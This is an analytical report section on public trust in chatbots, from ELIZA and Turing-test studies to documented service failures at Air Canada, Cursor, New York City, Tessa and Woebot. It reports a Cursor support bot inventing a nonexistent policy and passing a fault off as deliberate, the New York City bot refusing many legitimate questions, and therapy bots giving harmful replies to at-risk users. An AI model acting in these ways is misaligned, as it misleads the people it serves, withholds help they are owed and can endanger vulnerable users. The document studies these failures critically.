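| 2025, two partners | 23% | GPT-4o 21%, Llama 3.1 56%, GPT-4.5 73% | The rest of the choices |
| 2025, transcripts | 12% | GPT-4o 30%, 64% or 84%, depending on its instructions | 73% |

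In the test with two partners, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. ELIZA's scores are low throughout, so people do not take just any program for a human. Rathi and colleagues included ELIZA partly to check this, and their readers correctly identified it as a machine 88% of the time.

Oddly, though, ELIZA beat GPT-3.5 in 2023. Jones and Bergen suggested that its replies gave away so little that judges found no false statements or suspiciously obscure knowledge in them. ELIZA also lacked the helpful, wordy manner that people had come to associate with AI. Some judges thought it was too bad to be a modern program and must be an uncooperative person. As Weizenbaum had described, they were still supplying a reason for the replies, but they assumed rudeness rather than a therapist's technique.

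The language models' scores depended heavily on style. GPT-4o passed for human in 30% of transcripts when it was told only to persuade the judge. When it was told to write informally and make spelling mistakes, it passed in 84%, significantly more often than the real people did. GPT-4.5 benefited similarly from instructions to play a particular kind of person, and scored only 36% without them.

The judges' explanations fit these results. Those who suspected an AI mentioned unnatural replies, a lack of personality, a formal tone or grammar that was too perfect. Those who thought they had found a human mentioned an informal tone, a believable life story or a socially plausible manner. One judge was 100% confident that GPT-4o was human because it had typed "hbu" and "prob". Another was 100% confident that a real person was an AI because the replies seemed "too robotic".

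Readers who knew more about language models, or used them more, did no better. Readers also did not improve over the 50 transcripts, though nobody told them which answers were right. The judges who had held the conversations were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Colby had reasonably expected live interviews to be a harder test, but Rathi and colleagues suspect that the judges did not follow up on suspicious replies as much as they could have.

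Scholars still disagree about what such scores mean. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes people who think language models have passed the test and are therefore intelligent, those who think they have passed without being intelligent, and those who deny that they have passed. The dispute matters less for a shop's chatbot, because customers usually know they are talking to a program. The shop needs to know whether customers will believe what the chatbot tells them about refunds.

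### Citations, length and tone

Several experiments have measured how an answer's presentation affects people's trust in it, and citations have a strong effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had people ask a chatbot questions and showed them answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

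*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found much the same with a large sample representative of the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search results, but links and citations raised their trust in the AI's answers, even when the links were wrong or made up.

A small calculation shows why a citation nobody opens should count for little. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are right, and it attaches citations to 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The probability that an answer with a citation is right is

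(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 81%,

hardly more than the 80% for answers in general. Now suppose the user opens the cited page, and that the page supports 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If the page supports the answer, the probability that it is right becomes

(0.76 × 0.9) ÷ (0.76 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2) = 95%.

The remaining errors include outdated pages, which support a wrong answer perfectly well.

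Sources can therefore help people who use them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Adding an explanation to an answer made participants rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. They also did so when the explanation contradicted itself, so at least some of them were reading it critically. These findings are compatible with the result for random citations, because Ding and colleagues asked how much people trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues measured whether people relied on wrong answers.

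Fluent wording can raise trust too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study of medical advice by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, participants could not reliably tell AI-written replies from doctors', and they rated even inaccurate AI replies about as highly as the doctors'.

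Expressing doubt has the opposite effect to a confident tone. In an earlier experiment on medical questions, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), phrases like the one in the title made people less likely to agree with an AI system and made their own answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's own confidence. But Li and Aral's participants trusted the AI less when the display highlighted its level of confidence, even when that level was very high. Hedging helps the customer only if the chatbot does it more on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

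A RAG system can easily produce all of these features. ELIZA gave its users no sources to inspect, but it also gave them no facts, so misplaced trust could not leave them with a wrong fact, such as an incorrect return period.

### Has the trust been earned?

One reading of this record is that little has changed since ELIZA, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman has held a version of this view for decades. *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021) revisits her fieldwork at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the early 1980s, when she filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The machine could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, and none of what they said to each other. When they misunderstood an instruction, the machine often could not detect this and continued as normal.

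Suchman (2026) argues in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* that the important differences between people and machines remain despite all the changes in technology. When people talk, they work out together what they mean, and they draw on a situation that neither could fully describe in advance. Computers need digital input, and in her view this ability cannot be reduced to it. She does not deny that the systems are capable, but she wants to take the mystery out of them and direct attention to the people and companies responsible for what they do.

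A shop assistant who sees a customer frown at the words "credit note" can explain them, but the chatbot receives only what the customer types. Adding a camera would not resolve Suchman's objection, because it would only give the chatbot more digital input.

On the opposite reading, people trust current models because the models deserve more trust than ELIZA did. DOCTOR answered "I am not sad" with sympathy for the user's sadness. A current model would almost certainly interpret the sentence correctly, refer back to it later, and adjust its reply if corrected after a misreading. Current models also answer factual questions that ELIZA could only deflect, and in the Vals AI comparison ChatGPT was more accurate than the lawyers. Hofstadter's definition of the ELIZA effect covers only seeing more understanding in a program than "is warranted", so as programs become more capable, less of people's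 belief in them counts as an ELIZA effect.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a language model as ELIZA with a larger script, but a weaker one to Suchman, because her claim is about what conversation is, and accurate answers do not settle that. Models now do some of what she describes, such as asking what the user meant and repairing misunderstandings in text. Whether this counts as working out meaning together depends on how much access to the shared situation a participant needs.

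Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist, published two essays in May 2026 about his conversations with Anthropic's Claude. He named it Claudia, concluded that it was conscious and wrote that he would "totally forget" that such systems are machines. Gleick calls this a delusion and an example of the ELIZA effect. A feeling of being understood is poor evidence of understanding, because ELIZA produced that feeling with a few pages of rules. But the comparison with ELIZA does not show what a language model can understand. Readers could check ELIZA's script and see that nothing more was behind its replies, and nobody can check a language model in the same way.

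People can, however, judge whether to trust factual answers without accepting either side's view of conversation. Passengers have good reason to trust a railway timetable, which cannot converse, if the trains usually leave at the listed times. A shop that has checked its chatbot's answers to hundreds of questions about returns can tell customers how often those answers were right. Customers can learn almost nothing about the chatbot's accuracy from its friendly manner, long explanations or links that nobody has opened.

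## Wrong answers in service, from fixed and from generated replies

Few organisations publish checks of that kind, so outsiders know about wrong answers in service mainly from users' screenshots, journalists' tests, an audit and a small-claims tribunal ruling. Such cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody reports the conversations that went well, but their causes can be examined more closely. The stored text may be wrong, the program may choose the wrong item, or the reply may state something the item does not support. In some of the best-known cases, a person had written the reply, although people tend to assume, when a chatbot makes the news, that a language model made something up.

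### Two therapy apps and a child in danger

In 2018, the apps Woebot and Wysa used scripted replies to lead users through exercises for managing their moods. The BBC journalist Geoff White tested whether they would recognise a child in danger. *2.3.1 Safety*, part of an online text on digital mental health, reproduces some of the exchanges. White posed to Woebot as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot expressed sympathy, then said this showed "how much you care about connection" and called that "really kind of beautiful". When White added that the child was scared, it replied, "Rewrite your negative thought so that it's more balanced." Neither app told the supposed victim to seek emergency help, and both missed signs of eating disorders and drug use.

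These were selection errors, or gaps in the script that had the same effect. The line about connection might comfort someone who is lonely after an argument, and rewriting a negative thought is a standard exercise for people who worry too much. A therapist checking the list of replies would have had no reason to remove either one. Clinicians can approve every reply in advance, but they cannot check each one against every message that might trigger it, because there is no limit to what users can write.

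England's Children's Commissioner said that the apps were not "fit for purpose" for children. Woebot's makers updated the software and added a check that users were over 18. Touchkin, which makes Wysa, also promised an update but kept promoting the app to teenagers. It argued that Wysa would not increase the risk of self-harm even when it misclassified a message. That may be true, but a child who gets a breathing exercise instead of a helpline number still misses a chance to get help. An NHS trust in London was recommending Wysa for children at the time. The trust had tested the app with staff and young people but evidently had not found the problem.

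Wysa did badly again in 2026, when Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* rated it an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers because it celebrated eating-disorder behaviour and gave sexually inappropriate replies to testers posing as 13-year-olds. Wysa may have worked quite differently by then, so this is not evidence about scripted replies in particular. Common Sense Media also found that apps built for therapy were often no safer than general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that apps involving licensed professionals were safer.

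### Tessa's scripted praise

The chatbot Tessa delivered a course for women at risk of an eating disorder, in eight conversations about subjects such as exercise and the ideal of thinness. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team wrote Tessa's replies and then spent six months reading 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. The most common problem was that users gave answers the team had not expected.

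| Tessa's question | User's answer | Tessa's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What makes you feel good about yourself? | The user hated her looks and personality and had no friends | "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" |
| When did you feel best about your body? | When she was underweight | "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident" |
| What small goal for healthy eating would you like to set? | "Don't eat" | "Take a moment to pat yourself on the back" |
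| How could you avoid negative talk about your body? | By recognising that she was "only hurting myself" with it | A question about suicidal thoughts |

In the first three cases, the script praised the user whatever the answer was. The praise suited the answers the script's writers expected, and the store contained no reply for the others. In the last case, the words "hurting myself" triggered a crisis routine that the company running the software used in all its chatbots. The conversation looped until the user typed "I broke the bot" and left for good.

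The crisis routine made the opposite mistake to Woebot's, and the team had no setting that would avoid both. They switched off other triggers, such as "change the subject", but kept the crisis trigger in case somebody was in real danger. It went off nine times during the study.

Most of the other repairs were easy. The team replaced much of the praise with neutral lines and used software that classifies an answer as positive, negative or unsure, so that Tessa could reply differently to each. When a user answered "Don't eat", Tessa now thanked her for thinking about the question. This reply no longer rewarded the answer, but it still did not address it. Reading the transcripts took no more than 60 hours. In 26,305 lines of comments from 10 March 2020 onwards, the team found only a few minor errors. However, the reviewers had no common standard for what counted as a bad reply, so their study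 gives no error rate. Repairs could also cause new faults, as when the team added a reminder for people who had not entered their study number and some users then could not stop the program from sending them messages.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of users' answers, and cites the "great qualities" reply as evidence. Chan and colleagues do call Tessa a hybrid, but the "great qualities" reply was a standard line that Tessa gave whatever the user had written, and the algorithm was part of the fix for such replies. The algorithm also made mistakes, once answering "No, sorry" with "Great!", but it chose only from sentences that people had written.

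Despite these replies, the scripted course seems to have helped. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial in which 700 women at high risk received either Tessa's course or a place on a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen 0.19 standard deviations further in the Tessa group, so the average woman in that group did better than about 58% of the women on the waiting list. The odds of staying free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high with Tessa. For example, if 80 of every 100 women on the waiting list stayed free of one, about 90 of every 100 with Tessa would. The trial found no difference in depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

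The trial measured how women were doing after several months, while the transcript review examined individual replies. A program can do well in such a trial even if some of its replies harm the people who get them. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, since the women on it got no help from the study while they waited.

### Tessa after the upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had funded Tessa's development and later offered it to the public. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added generative AI to answer users' questions. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot how it supported people with eating disorders. Its list of ideas included "healthy eating habits", and when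 she asked for more, it gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent in her screenshots.

At the time, NEDA was also closing its telephone helpline after more than 20 years. In March its chief executive, Liz Thompson, had told the helpline's volunteers that the charity would begin to "pivot" to AI-assisted technology, meaning Tessa. She later said that closing the helpline and using Tessa were separate decisions.

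Nobody has published what text, if any, the model had to work from, so the error is hard to classify. The model gave ordinary dieting advice that, as Maxwell acknowledged, might sound harmless to most people. The advice was dangerous because of who was asking, which Tessa's original writers had taken into account in every line.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who knew. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved. There had also been earlier complaints:

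- In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps. Rauws said that this text was scripted. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the research team, denied that her team had written it.
- In early 2023, according to Rauws, NEDA told Cass about another reply that broke its guidelines, and this one came from the generative feature. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

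Both sides could be telling the truth about the second complaint. Someone at NEDA may have reported a bad reply without knowing that a model had written it, since a generated sentence looks the same as a scripted one. The contract might show whether NEDA had agreed to the upgrade, but neither side has published it. The first complaint is at least as worrying for anyone who trusts fixed replies. If Rauws was right, Tessa was giving users a scripted line that none of the clinicians responsible for the script recognised.

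### The refund Air Canada did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's website stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

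Moffatt relied on the reply, bought two full-price tickets for about $1,640 in total, and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused. After almost three months of emails, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the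 chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there.

The link did not help the airline either. Rivers saw no reason why customers should know that one part of a website was more trustworthy than another, or check one against the other. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

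As a small-claims decision of this tribunal, the ruling does not bind other courts. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the decision leaves open whether such terms could protect a company from liability for its chatbot's mistakes.

The decision records that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and it defines a chatbot only as an automated system that responds to a person's input. It therefore does not support the many commentators who took the case as an example of AI making things up. The law firm Manatt, for instance, called its article *AI Gone Wild* and described the refund policy as one the chatbot had "fabricated".

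The circumstances suggest, but don't prove, that the reply was stored. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies let a language model write to their customers. The reply reads as if a customer service department wrote it, with a link in the right place and the name of the form to fill in. The promise to update the chatbot is also consistent with a text that somebody could edit. If the reply was stored, this was a store error. A technique for preventing hallucinations would have made no difference, but comparing the chatbot's answers with the pages they linked to would have caught the mistake.

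### A login policy from "Sam"

The Cursor case is a much clearer example of invention. Cursor is an AI coding assistant, and in April 2025 users found that switching devices logged them out. Fortune reported that those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new policy. According to eWeek, the email said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a chatbot and the policy did not exist. Users complained on Reddit and Hacker News, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* notes reports of cancelled subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy.

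Cursor has not published what Sam could search. Since no document could have contained the policy, the email was a composition error, probably caused by a gap in the store. Many software companies limit a subscription to one device, so the model may have reproduced a rule from its training data. A claim checker would have had a good chance of stopping the email, because nothing in Cursor's documents could support it.

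Sam should have declined to answer and alerted the engineers. The users were reporting a fault, but Sam's reply presented it as a deliberate decision, which gave them a reason to stop reporting it and start cancelling. The human name made this worse because readers had no cue to doubt the email, whereas Moffatt knew that the reply he got came from a chatbot.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and, The Markup (2024) reported, drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. Kevin Kim, whose department worked on the chatbot, discussed it at a panel and said of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government."

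In March 2024, The Markup and another local newsroom, THE CITY, tested the chatbot on the law. It told them that "landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." Quartz pointed out that this contradicted the city's own website. With some exceptions, it has been illegal there since 2008 to turn tenants away because of a lawful source of income. The chatbot also told businesses that they could take a share of their workers' tips and that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law requires them to accept.

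The correct rule was on the city's website, at least for the question about landlords. The newsrooms could see the replies but not the retrieved passages, so they could not tell whether the search or the model caused the errors.

The city kept the chatbot online but, according to THE CITY (2024), added a more prominent warning that the tool was a "beta product", told users to "always double-check its information using the provided links", and advised them not to treat the replies as legal advice. A few weeks earlier, the tribunal in British Columbia had rejected a similar demand that customers check a chatbot's answers. Warning users beforehand is fairer than expecting them to follow a link unprompted, but if they have to read the linked pages anyway, the chatbot gives them little more than a search would.

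The city also corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot now often refused questions it should have answered. One of the city's weekly reports showed that it had failed to answer 23 of 48 suitable questions, including who the mayor was. When the auditors asked about rubbish disposal for businesses, the chatbot replied that its knowledge was limited to city government topics. They asked again in the same words and got a detailed answer.

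Small changes in wording could also change the answer. A question about summer programmes got a useful answer when it was worded with "5 year old kid", but not with "kid 5 year old". "NYC" and "nyc" could produce different results, a problem that A.L.I.C.E. had avoided in the 1990s by converting every message to capitals. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording puts people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage.

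City officials defended the chatbot by saying that it was over 95% accurate, had almost no hallucinations, and received negative feedback on only about 2.25% of replies. The auditors found problems with how the officials had counted.

The officials had calculated accuracy as a share of the questions recorded in their report, instead of all questions asked. Suppose users ask 100 questions, the officials record 93 of them, and reviewers judge 89 of the replies accurate. Accuracy is then 96% by the officials' method and 89% by the auditors'. With all questions included, the actual figures for August 2025 were between 84.8% and 92.7%. The officials had also left out replies they classed as having "room for improvement". Their report for that month listed no inconsistent replies, though the auditors found some without much trouble.

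Officials and auditors also disagree about whether to measure negative feedback as a share of ratings or of questions. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the replies, 50 of them negatively. That is 71% of the ratings but about 2% of the questions. By using the 2% figure, the officials count everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' 71% is not a good estimate either, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating. Wrong answers can also get good ratings, as a landlord who welcomed the answer about rental assistance might well have given it a thumbs up.

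In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February, with a notice that the "beta test has ended".

### Woebot with and without a language model

Cases from different organisations cannot show which design makes fewer mistakes, because the users, subjects and amount of testing all differ. A fairer method is to assign people at random to two versions of one chatbot, as Woebot's makers did in October 2023. In *Safety and User Experience*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) report that 79 adults used a rule-based version for two weeks and 81 used one in which a language model wrote replies.

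The second version kept the model under close control. Each message and reply went through several checks:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user might harm themselves or others. If it found any, the model never received the message, and the app offered a list of helplines.
2. Another classifier looked for messages that were off topic, including gibberish and attempts to override the app's instructions, and steered the user back to the exercise.
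3. The model wrote a reply under fixed rules, such as giving no diagnosis and no medical advice.
4. A content filter from Microsoft checked the message and the reply for hateful, sexual or violent content and for references to self-harm.
5. The app checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words.

When the generative version summed up a user's problem and asked whether it had understood, users said yes 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based version. The two groups reported nearly the same satisfaction, at 23.5 and 24 points out of 32, and a similar bond with the app. About two thirds of the generative group correctly guessed which version they had, but only a third of the rule-based group did, so many people in both groups may have thought they were using the generative version.

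The team, all from Woebot's company, read all 2,207 generated replies afterwards and found none that broke the rules. This is encouraging, but with no failures in 2,207 independent replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.14%. At that rate, an app that sends a million replies would break its rules more than a thousand times. The rules also covered only advice, diagnosis, offensive language and off-topic answers. When one user wrote only that they felt hungover, the model replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers called this reply undesirable, but it didn't break any of the rules.

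The study also does not report how often the classifier missed worrying language, the kind of failure the BBC had tested for. The classifier detected such language about equally often in both groups. People who had a suicide plan or had recently attempted suicide could not take part. In an emergency, both versions relied on the same classifier and the same fixed response, so the trial compared generated and scripted replies only for less dangerous conversations.

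Woebot's makers never released the generative version for general use. They closed the app on 30 June 2025 for regulatory and financial reasons, not because of any particular wrong answer. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the medical news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing authorisation. The regulator had also not worked out how to handle language models, which she wanted to use.

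### Symptoms, satisfaction and truth

Other health studies mostly compare a chatbot with no treatment, a self-help book or human care. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) combined 15 of these studies, nine of rule-based chatbots and six of chatbots based on language models. The table gives the average improvement over the comparison group, in standard deviations.

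| Symptoms | Design | Studies | Improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Rule-based | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Depression | Language model | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Anxiety | Rule-based | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety | Language model | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

Only the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression is statistically significant, and it is small. The language models have larger average effects, but their intervals are wide enough to include both a large benefit and considerable harm. There are too few studies to tell whether the designs are equally good, so Du and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the difference is "not practically significant". The comparison is also indirect. For example, three of the five anxiety studies of language models compared them with human care, while most studies of rule-based chatbots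 compared them with a book or no treatment.

Claims that "AI chatbots" improve mental health are often based on studies of the older technology. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, another review, notes that most of the chatbots in earlier research used predefined responses or static data. Users also continue to rate rule-based chatbots highly. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with one in everyday use, though it relied on a user survey and had no comparison group.

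None of these studies counts wrong replies. Symptom scores are averaged over all participants, so a few harmful conversations hardly affect them. Du and colleagues also excluded people at risk of suicide, for whom a wrong reply could matter most.

Outside health care, the UK government has tested GOV.UK Chat, a RAG system that answers questions from pages on the government's website. In January 2024, the Government Digital Service reported on its first trial with users. Nearly 70% of them found the answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied with the experience. However, the team judged that the answers were not accurate enough for a government site, and found a few cases of hallucination. Users could not easily notice these errors, since people who ask about a rule usually do not know it. The team also found that some users played down the risk of wrong answers because they trusted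 GOV.UK.
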